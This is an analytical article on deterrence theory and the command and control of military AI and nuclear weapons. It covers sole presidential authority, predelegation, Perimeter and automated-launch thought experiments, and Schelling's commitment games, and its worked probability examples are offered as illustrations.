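# Command and control of military AI and the credibility of deterrence

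## Deterrence, credibility and military command

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade an adversary not to act by threatening to punish the act or make it fail. Its modern theory developed after 1945 around nuclear weapons and is mostly about beliefs. A government with a large arsenal can fail to deter an adversary that doubts the weapons would ever be used, or that expects to be attacked whatever it does. Both beliefs depend partly on who can order the weapons into use, who can stop them, and which machines supply the information and relay the order. Artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over some of this work in the past few years, so long-standing questions about military command now apply to AI systems too.

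### Threats and assurances

Theorists divide coercion into deterrence and compellence, which is the use of a threat to make an adversary do something or undo something it has done. Telling an adversary not to cross a border is a deterrent demand, while telling it to withdraw troops that have already crossed is a compellent one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in distinguishing the two by the status quo, which deterrence upholds and compellence tries to change. Deterrence has failed once a state has had to use force, whereas a compellent campaign can include limited force to press the demand. This division is Western, and Lonergan notes that Russia tends to see deterrence as a continuum that extends into war.

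A deterrent threat can work by punishment, which makes acting more harmful to the adversary (cross the border and we will destroy your refineries), or by denial, which makes acting less beneficial (the minefields and air defences will stop you). In Schaub's (2009) account, the adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, and either kind of threat succeeds when it makes defying worth less than complying.

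Credibility is the adversary's belief that the state will carry out its threat if the adversary does not comply. Assurance is the adversary's belief that it will escape punishment if it does. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have concentrated on credibility and neglected assurance, although coercion needs both. The word "assurance" can be confusing because governments also use it for promises to defend their allies. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the two meanings, describing coercive assurance as a conditional message to a state under threat: "if you comply, I will not harm you".

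Those two aims conflict, a problem Pauly (2025) calls the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. The book's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, attributes the dilemma to the steps that coercers take to make their threats more credible and more severe. These steps also weaken the assurance, and a target that expects to suffer whether or not it complies has no reason to give in.

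### The condition for a threat to deter

A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let p be the chance, as the adversary believes it, of punishment after defiance. Let r be the believed chance of punishment despite compliance. L is the loss that punishment would inflict, and B is what the adversary gains by defying. An adversary that defies collects B and runs a risk p of losing L, so defiance is worth B − pL. An adversary that complies gains nothing and still runs the risk r, so compliance is worth −rL. It complies when −rL is greater than B − pL. Rearranged, the threat deters when

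(p − r)L > B.

What deters is the gap between p and r. Here are four cases, all with L = 100.

| Case | p | r | B | Value of defying | Value of complying | (p − r)L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong assurance | 0.30 | 0.02 | 10 | −20 | −2 | 28 | Deters |
| Weak assurance | 0.30 | 0.25 | 10 | −20 | −25 | 5 | Fails |
| Near-certain punishment, very weak assurance | 0.90 | 0.85 | 10 | −80 | −85 | 5 | Fails |
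| Weak assurance plus denial | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4 | −26 | −25 | 5 | Deters |

The first two rows contain the same threat, but it fails in the second because the adversary there thinks complying will probably gain it little safety. With these values of p, B and L, the threat works only while r stays below 0.20. The threat in the third row is far more credible than in the first, but it also fails because r has risen along with p. A more destructive weapon helps little when p and r are this close. With a gap of 0.05, L would have to exceed 200 before the threat worked, and with no gap, no loss would be large enough. Denial, in the last row, reduces B, so it can make a threat work even when the assurance is poor.

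The condition also covers compellence, if B stands for what the adversary keeps by refusing the demand.

This simplified model assumes a risk-neutral adversary, one that regards a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 30. Real leaders may accept a certain loss much larger than the expected one to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, or may gamble if they think they are losing anyway. The model also uses a single L for both branches, though an accidental launch might do less damage than a deliberate reprisal, and it leaves out bluffing and learning over repeated encounters. The values of p and r are the adversary's estimates, which may be badly wrong, and as Lonergan points out, a threat's effectiveness depends on how the adversary perceives it. The numbers are useful for showing the direction of a change's effect, but not for forecasting a crisis.

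### Command and control

Command and control is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to give, carry out or stop orders. For nuclear weapons, US doctrine separates the authority from the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, while nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

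*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy assigned to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The system has to detect and characterise an attack, adapt nuclear plans, connect the president with advisers, receive and execute the president's orders, and manage the forces afterwards. NC3 therefore includes early warning as well as launch orders.

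Much of this machinery exists to protect a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are the most likely forces to survive because they are the hardest to find. But a surviving submarine will not retaliate if it never receives an order, so an attacker might try decapitation, which means killing the leaders or cutting their communications before they can respond. If either side comes to think it would gain by striking first, the confrontation lacks what strategists call crisis stability.

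Control affects both p and r in the condition. If the adversary puts the chance that a leader would order retaliation at 0.40, and the chance that the order would get through and the forces obey it at 0.75, then p is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, the figure in the table. If the adversary then finds a way to cut communications and the 0.75 drops to 0.25, p falls to 0.10, even though the leader is as resolute as before. With r at 0.02 and the other values unchanged, (p − r)L is 8, and the threat no longer deters.

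As for r, an adversary that complies may still suffer because the other side's leader is insincere and strikes anyway. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* addresses this doubt about the coercer's intentions and traces the credibility of an assurance to the coercer's power and reputation for restraint. But even a sincere and restrained leader can give assurances only about weapons they control. A false alarm, a disobedient officer, an intruder or a faulty program could each set off an attack that nobody in authority wanted, and an adversary that worries about these will raise its estimate of r.

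A single change in command can alter both p and r. If the leader in the example lets subordinates retaliate without waiting for an order, under the same policy the leader would have followed, a broken link can no longer stop retaliation, and p rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If the adversary's fear of an unauthorised attack also raises r from 0.02 to 0.15, (p − r)L falls from 28 to 25, so the threat deters by a smaller margin even though it is more credible. A small enough rise in r would have increased the margin, so the direction of the effect is an empirical question. Lonergan makes a similar point about autonomous weapons and AI agents, in propositions she offers for researchers to test. These systems may make a threat more credible if a state can signal that it has them, but they may ruin reassurance if the state cannot easily reverse the decision, or if the adversary merely suspects that it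 cannot.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the central problem of nuclear command its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Hays matches "always" to the official term "positive control" and "never" to "negative control".

Many safeguards serve one half of this dilemma at the expense of the other. US procedures require more than one person to verify an order, and divide secret knowledge so that nobody holds all of it. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon, and Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process down. These safeguards help with "never", but each extra person or code is also one more thing that an attack could remove when "always" matters most. Handing out codes in advance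 would help with "always" but weaken "never".

"Always" corresponds closely to p and "never" to r, but Feaver's dilemma concerns whether the weapons obey, while credibility also depends on the will of whoever gives the order. A state whose weapons obey perfectly can still bluff, which keeps p down, and can still attack an adversary that has complied, which keeps r up. Some strategists have therefore looked for ways of tying hands, which means making a threat believable by making it more damaging, or impossible, to back down. Schelling's argument that a state can gain by giving up some control is one example.

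### Who or what decides

Writers on military AI usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. An automated launch system can release weapons without a further human decision once somebody has switched it on, so it puts humans on the loop or out of it.

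These labels do not fully describe how much control a person has. A supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack is on the loop in name only. The labels also apply to single steps. An officer may have to approve every launch, and so be in the loop, while software alone decides which radar returns the officer sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a February 2025 workshop, reports that participants also raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to.

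Classifying military AI systems by who or what controls them is more useful for deterrence. Control is unified when one recognised authority can both order the use of a system and prevent it. It is delegated when that authority has passed the decision to a subordinate or a machine, within limits set beforehand. It is split when two or more parties each have a recognised power to veto the system's use or to act independently. It is contested when someone without recognised authority, or the system itself, may block, alter or take over its operation. Control is verifiable when outsiders can check who or what controls a system without relying on its owner's word.

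One system can fit several of these descriptions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter, a Soviet system that watched for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. Control would have been unified until that transfer and delegated after it. An intruder able to feed Perimeter false readings would also have made control contested. If Moscow had let foreign inspectors examine the equipment, control would have been at least partly verifiable too. With commercial AI, a company and a military may each hold some control over the same model, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, and the military may then delegate tasks to that model.

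### AI in military command in late 2026

Armed forces now use AI widely in conventional command. The best public evidence comes from the United States. The Pentagon's main tool is Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to apply AI to surveillance data. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) names the company Palantir as the system's lead integrator and describes how the software merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface, where users identify targets, weigh their options and track results. Its uses have spread to the disposition of forces, simulation and logistics. A separate portal, GenAI.mil, gives the department's staff access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

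*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said at a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September. The official linked the growth to the war against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. Both men were promoting the system, and the number of strikes doesn't show how many of the targets the software had proposed or how carefully anyone checked them.

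Chinese officials have also drawn conclusions from the same war. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. His article is evidence of how Beijing interprets American practice, but it provides little information about what Chinese forces have fielded.

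Nuclear uses of AI are more limited. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of NC3. Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that in August 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said AI would help analysts and improve decision-making but would not replace humans for key decisions. This is consistent with earlier American pledges of human control.

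Nuclear warning has used older forms of automation for decades. Hays traces them to the air-defence computers of the 1950s and to satellites that by the 1970s could automatically detect a missile's exhaust plume. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated. This history helps explain why sources appear to disagree about AI in NC3, since much of the disagreement probably comes down to what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop concluded that AI was already present in parts of NC3, chiefly in early warning and signals processing. A few months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The workshop counted "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules, and its participants could not tell whether the United States was considering generative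 models for the same work.

The limits on nuclear use may also matter less than they seem. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), a speech from September, says the most consequential risks may come from AI that has no authority over nuclear weapons but changes what commanders believe and how fast they decide. A year earlier, Shanahan had named Project Maven among the seemingly unrelated systems whose output could feed into nuclear decisions. Rivals have to guess from outside how AI affects a state's nuclear decisions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that states would assume the worst and believe an adversary had tied automated launches to its early-warning systems. A state that believed this of its rival would assign r a high value, whether or not the system existed.

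## Unified control by a single authority

Unified control is the simplest arrangement for a deterrent. The case for it runs like this:

1. A threat deters only if the adversary expects the forces to obey an order to carry it out.
2. The adversary must also expect those forces to hold back if it complies.
3. When one authority alone can order force or withhold it, nobody else can block the order and nobody else can give one, so the adversary can expect both obedience and restraint.
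4. That authority can also bargain, because it has the power to keep the promises it makes.

In the condition (p − r)L > B, expected obedience raises p and expected restraint lowers r. A deterrent needs both obedience and restraint, but it is less clear that a single authority can supply them.

The bargaining advantage of unified control is clearest in a case where the person making a promise lacked that control. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts how General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, grew worried about President Trump's behaviour at the end of Trump's first term. Milley called his Chinese counterpart to give an assurance that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, he later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch, not the chain of command.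 He could tell Beijing what he believed, but he could not have kept the promise if the president had decided otherwise.

### The US president's sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Knight-Boyle traces this power to Harry Truman, who took control of atomic weapons in August 1945 after playing little part in the orders that sent the first bombs to Japan. The National Security Council wrote the rule down in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from any general too eager to use it, so sole authority began as a safeguard against use. During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for it, since a president who could respond within minutes was supposed to deter a surprise attack. Successive presidents have also refused any agreement with allies that would limit this freedom.

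Much of the command system exists to send out the president's order quickly. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president proves his or her identity with a code on a card, the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. If an attack destroyed the centre, a command aircraft could take over. Crews could fire land-based missiles about two minutes after receiving the message, and submarines would be ready to fire in about 15. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles fire if two crews turn their keys, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse.

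Other procedures prevent anyone else from launching. Crews check the message against codes from a locked safe, two officers must turn their keys together, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. The message also carries the codes that unlock the weapons. These measures protect well against a launch the president has not ordered, but almost not at all against a bad order from the president. Officers in a missile bunker do not know why an order has come, and they presume it is legal. Only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that these officers would ask questions and would have to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to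 a refusal.

How much these officers could do depends on a distinction Feaver draws between cases in which the military wakes the president and cases in which the president wakes the military. A president who asks for a nuclear strike without any warning of an attack leaves plenty of time for questions, but one who has just heard that missiles are coming may have less than ten minutes to decide. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going mad in peacetime but saw little protection against one who behaved erratically in a war. An adversary also has most reason to think hard about r during a war. If it suspects that the president may attack whatever it does, it will not be much reassured to know that nobody else can order an attack.

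Supporters of sole authority worry that limits on the president could delay the response to an imminent attack and make American commitments less credible to adversaries and allies, according to a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This is a serious objection to requiring a second person to approve retaliation. It is a weaker objection to bills introduced in 2025 that would restrict only the first use of nuclear weapons, although officials might then have to argue during a crisis about which rule applied.

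### One authority is one target

If only one person can order retaliation, an attacker has an obvious reason to aim at that person. Suppose an attempt at decapitation has a 0.4 chance of success, and that a leader who survives and stays in contact would retaliate with probability 0.8. Then

p = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Now suppose a subordinate may act once the leader has gone, and would do so with probability 0.7. This adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which gives

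p = 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.76.

The table adds two further cases.

| Arrangement | Chance of decapitation | Surviving leader retaliates | Subordinate retaliates after decapitation | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 0.40 | 0.80 | none has authority | 0.48 |
| Leader, then subordinate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Leader alone, better protected | 0.05 | 0.80 | none has authority | 0.76 |
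| Reluctant leader, then subordinate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Delegation also makes the leader a less attractive target. When only the leader can act, a decapitation attempt cuts the chance of retaliation from 0.80 to 0.48. With a subordinate standing by, it cuts the chance only to 0.76.

A state can reach 0.76 without delegating anything if it reduces the chance of decapitation to 0.05. Airborne command posts, spare communications links and a clear line of succession all help, but they are expensive and hard to test. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that much of the literature assumes a secure second-strike capability is easy to obtain, and that weaknesses in command and control undermine this assumption.

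Even the line of succession can be unclear. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reproduces a military aide's notes from President Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs in March 1964. According to the notes, if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, the defence secretary held authority. But the country had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was by law next in line for the presidency.

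On these figures, delegation seems much the better choice, since r would have to rise by more than 0.28 to cancel the gain. But a subordinate's authority adds to p only when an attack has removed the leader, whereas the risk of misuse may last as long as the orders remain in force. The condition also covers only the adversary's incentives, and a government has its own reasons to fear an unauthorised launch, including the retaliation it would provoke.

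### Whether a surviving leader would retaliate

The figure of 0.8 for a surviving leader is questionable. By the time the leader has to choose, deterrence has already failed. Retaliation cannot undo the damage and may provoke another attack on what is left. A leader who cares only about consequences might therefore do nothing, and an adversary that foresees this will assign a low value to p, however well the communications work.

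Kos, in *A Sobering Duty*, studied each US president's experience of nuclear command and found that most were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war. Many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. This supports the doubt that a president would retaliate, but does not settle it. A president's horror at a peacetime briefing is a poor guide to what they would do after losing several cities, when anger, a sense of duty or the hope of stopping the next wave of attacks might lead them to retaliate.

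Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an adversary. If r is zero, B is 10 and L is 1,000, any p above 0.01 is enough. This helps explain how a threat that would be irrational to carry out can still deter a cautious opponent. Such a threat works less well against small provocations, because the adversary may see almost no chance that the leader would accept national destruction over one.

Governments have tried to solve this by making the threat less suicidal. Burr describes how President Nixon asked why he had no limited and credible alternatives to the enormous strikes in the existing war plan. Nixon in 1974 and Jimmy Carter in 1980 directed the Pentagon to prepare some. A smaller strike reduces L but may raise p enough to more than compensate, because the adversary still has something to lose and the leader has an option short of all-out war.

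In the last row of the table, the leader is much more reluctant to retaliate than the subordinate, so an attempt at decapitation raises the chance of retaliation from 0.20 to 0.40. An attacker who knew this would prefer to leave the leader alive.

### Orders that arrive late

A state can have one undisputed authority and still be unable to carry out that authority's orders promptly. Truman's power over the bomb had almost no legal limits, yet in the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. Its commander said in 1948 that a single bomber might take up to five days to get off the ground. By 1957 the command needed two hours to go to war.

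Command still had human weak points after forces became faster. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the president was separated from his military aide, and hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, which the FBI later found in a hospital bin. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about Nixon's state of mind and told officers to check with either him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would not have been obliged to follow this instruction. If they had, somebody other than the president would in practice have held a veto, while the United States still appeared to have a single nuclear authority. A foreign government that learned of the instruction would have had reason to lower its estimates of both p and r.

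### Advance authority for human commanders

In the 1950s the United States had very little early warning and no efficient way to pass orders from the president to the forces. Dwight Eisenhower responded by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice usually called predelegation. He began in April 1956 with air-defence forces, which could use the weapons against bombers attacking US territory.

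Broader instructions followed in 1959. The attacks they covered included missiles fired at the United States from a submarine and a major assault on large American forces abroad, according to the declassified text (Burr, 2001). Commanders could act only if they had no time or no means to consult the president, and their authority lapsed once they could reach him or a successor. An assault on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

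Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself because he feared that careless wording would let an officer assume the authority by accident or on false information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) included similar precautions in the orders they passed down. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the emergency provisions for Strategic Air Command apply when approved procedures have authenticated a nuclear attack and the commander cannot contact the Joint Chiefs. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander must warn crews on their way to retaliate that they might be recalled before reaching the target.

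Secrecy limited how much these instructions could deter. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, and their existence did not become public until the early 1980s. If Moscow knew nothing about them, they made retaliation more likely but had no effect on p, the adversary's estimate, and gave Moscow no new reason to fear an unauthorised attack. Soviet leaders may well have guessed that such orders existed, but the American papers cannot show what they believed.

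The orders in force under Johnson, code-named "Furtherance", were much cruder. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. China could therefore have suffered a nuclear attack because of something the Soviet Union had done, and could not have prevented it by showing restraint.

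The record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, now at the National Security Archive, describes the orders as a way to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. Johnson's advisers nevertheless wanted to change them, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the existing version "dangerous". The revised orders allowed commanders to retaliate against one country alone and to limit their response, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

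Later presidents withdrew the remaining grants of authority. According to Knight-Boyle, the last known formal grant, to the commander of North American air defence, ended in 1992. Submarine crews could physically launch without outside codes until 1997. Kehler attributes the withdrawal to risks that had come to outweigh the benefits. Better warning and communications had also changed the balance by giving the president a better chance of deciding in time. In terms of the worked example, the United States stopped relying on the subordinate and spent its money on protecting the leader's ability to give orders.

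### Letters of last resort

Britain prepares for decapitation differently. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which goes into a safe aboard every submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The captain consults it if an attack has cut off contact with the political leadership. The crew does not need a code from London because, as Narang (2019) notes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the submarine carries all the information required for a launch.

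A letter that ordered or forbade retaliation would keep the decision with the prime minister even after the prime minister's death, while one that told the captain to use his or her own judgement would delegate it. Because the contents are secret, an adversary has to allow for retaliation whatever the instructions are. This secrecy helps deter a decapitation strike, but it does not bind a reluctant prime minister, who can secretly write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to the same danger of decapitation.

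### When regional nuclear powers delegate

Newer nuclear states face the choice with smaller arsenals and less money. Because reliable data on these states were scarce, Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) proposed a general framework for studying them. Scholars have built on his distinction between assertive control, in which political leaders tightly control the weapons, and delegative control, in which military commanders can use them without further help from those leaders. If communications fail, an assertive system tends to "fail safe", leaving the weapons unused, while a delegative system tends to "fail deadly", meaning the people holding the weapons can still fire them.

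Narang argues that this division is too rigid because every state must eventually hand usable weapons to the people who will fire them, and states differ in when they do so.

| When usable weapons pass to their operators | Narang's examples | Reason for the timing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | United States in the Cold War, British submarines, probably France | Trust in crews and procedures | Small risks that accumulate over years |
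| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, possibly India | Communications may not survive the first attacks | Inexperienced units handling weapons under stress |
| Middle of a war | South Africa; Israel for much of the Cold War | A visible nuclear move may bring in an outside power | Waiting until it is too late |
| Very late, perhaps after a nuclear attack | China | Fear of unauthorised use outweighs fear of delay | The force may never receive the order |

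An officer with a working weapon and no lock on it is able to fire without authority, even if the law requires an order from the capital. Narang infers much of this classification from public sources about very secret systems, and he assessed China before news emerged of its large new missile fields.

Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons could change quickly in a crisis. It keeps them under central control in peacetime, when it has little reason to expect a surprise Indian attack. If the Indian army mobilised, Narang expects Pakistan to assemble its short-range nuclear missiles and prepare to move them towards the front, where the crews might be able to fire them without a code. India would then have to take the nuclear threat more seriously, so p would rise. But r would rise too, because even if India's army halted, India's safety would depend on the judgement and nerves of individual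 battery commanders. A retired commander of India's nuclear forces has suggested that India would try to block Pakistan's communications. This could backfire if the missiles fail deadly, because a battery that has lost contact with headquarters cannot receive an order to hold fire.

### AI as a support for one decision-maker

States that want one person to control the decision to use nuclear weapons may see AI as a way to avoid delegating it. Missiles fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, argues that AI could detect an attack sooner and combine intelligence reports faster, which would give the president more time to think. If software saved two minutes, a president with ten minutes to decide would have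 twelve. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, goes further and says he wants AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), with the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president.

AI could also help an order get through, for example by finding a working route when an attack has destroyed satellites or ground stations. In the worked example, this would raise p by lowering the chance that the leader loses contact with the forces, without giving anyone else authority. Hays sees similar promise in replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, but warns that this would create new vulnerabilities to hacking and electronic attack.

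Shanahan is more worried about errors that nobody notices. A mistake in one model could spread through connected systems, and automation bias could keep people from catching it. If the model is outside NC3, the president might not know that AI had shaped the advice. McGuire's distinction between informing a decision and making one is therefore harder to maintain than it sounds.

New dependencies can also weaken safeguards that rely on separation. American warning teams compare infrared satellites with ground radars because the two work on different physical principles and are unlikely to give false alarms at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives a false alarm once in 100 checks, independently of the other. Both will then give one together once in 10,000 checks. If a single AI model interprets both feeds, and once in 1,000 checks makes an error that causes a false alarm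 from both, joint false alarms become about 11 times as common. A designer could reduce this risk by giving each sensor its own separately built software.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress included a statement of policy, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that validate an order and the requirement for positive human action to execute it. This policy protects the launch procedure more directly than it protects the information reaching the president.

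Even perfect warning and communications would not change the leader's willingness to retaliate. If the leader in the example could never lose contact with the forces, the chance of retaliation would rise from 0.48 to 0.80, but no higher. For the reluctant leader, with no subordinate to take over, the limit would be 0.20.

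## Delegating the decision to a machine

One way to deal with a leader who would probably not retaliate is to take the decision away from people. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. As Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains, it would go off by itself if the United States came under attack, and nobody could stop it. Kahn meant it as a caricature of the view that any nuclear war would be instant and total. But it would solve the problem of the reluctant leader, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader's decision.

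Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, which shows how giving up control can help. Two drivers steer straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses, but each would rather lose than die. If the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the second sees this, the second has to swerve, because only the second can still prevent the crash. The tactic fails if the second driver doesn't see it or has just thrown out a wheel too.

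### A small commitment game

Suppose a challenger can advance or stay out. If it advances, the defender can yield or punish.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger advances, defender yields | +10 | −10 |
| Challenger advances, defender punishes | −100 | −80 |

If the challenger advances, the defender loses 10 by yielding and 80 by punishing, so it yields. The challenger foresees this and advances, whatever the defender has threatened.

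Now the defender installs a machine that punishes any advance automatically. Let q be the chance, as the challenger believes it, that the machine is active. If the machine is off, the defender yields as before. Advancing is then worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

Staying out is worth 0, so the machine deters the challenger once q exceeds 10/110, or about 9 per cent. (The condition (p − r)L > B would put the threshold at 10 per cent, because under it the adversary keeps its gain even when punished, whereas here the challenger loses it.) In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) derived the same threshold as 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss from punishment divided by the gain from a successful advance. In this game X is 10.

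The challenger may advance despite the machine, either because it doesn't believe the machine exists or because it wants the territory far more than the defender supposed. The defender then loses 80 instead of 10 if the machine is active. If f is the chance of such a failure and the machine is certain to respond, the defender's average loss is 80f. Without the machine, the challenger always advances and the defender loses 10. The machine is worth having only if f is below one in eight.

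Schelling's remedy is to threaten a chance of punishment. Suppose a lottery gives the machine a 10 per cent chance of responding to an advance. That is above the 9 per cent threshold, so the threat still deters, but the defender's average loss from a failure is now 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. The defender is better off with this threat as long as f is below 10/17, or about 59 per cent.

The machine may also fire without provocation. Let u be the chance that an active machine attacks a challenger that has stayed out. Staying out is then worth −100qu to the challenger, and the machine deters only if

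q > 10/(110 − 100u).

| Chance of unprovoked attack (u) | Belief needed to deter (q) | Defender's average loss when the machine is on and the challenger stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 4 |
| 0.125 | 10.3% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 40 |
| 0.90 | 50.0% | 72 |

As u rises, the challenger's threshold hardly moves at first, while the defender's losses climb quickly. At u = 0.125 the defender does no better than if it had yielded, although the machine still deters very well. These risks are also for a single confrontation. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of misfiring each year has a 13 per cent chance of misfiring at least once in 14 years. The game also leaves out the challenger's option to destroy the machine rather than tolerate it, which becomes more tempting as u rises.

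### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling thought that a crisis could create the same kind of risk as a lottery over nuclear war, without any government having to hold one. He argued that a state should ordinarily threaten that it will act, because saying that it may act admits that it is free not to. He made an exception for threats whose final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could start a war that neither government would choose. If Soviet aggression raised that risk, Moscow had a reason to hold back even if it was sure that Washington would never deliberately start a nuclear war.

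Schelling applied this to the Western troops in Europe, who could not have stopped a full Soviet invasion. He described their role as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as the invader moved from one to the next. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and deterrence fails, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war. The state has to create the risk by doing something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping the war under control, rather than simply announcing the odds, and it has to share that risk.

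Another of Schelling's examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and promises to slow down once the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker believes the threat because the danger has already begun, but that also means the car may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply.

Schelling also imagined a machine that works this way, which Johnson (2023) describes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*. Schelling's "little black box" might start a war on any given day and keeps running until the adversary meets its owner's demands. If the daily chance were 1 per cent, the chance of war within 30 days would be 26 per cent. The black box is better suited to compellence than Kahn's machine, which makes punishment certain only after a particular act, because it puts pressure on an adversary that is doing nothing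 new.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments have other ways to make a threat believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides them into two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, such as making a public promise that voters would be angry to see broken. Leaders sink costs by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilising troops.

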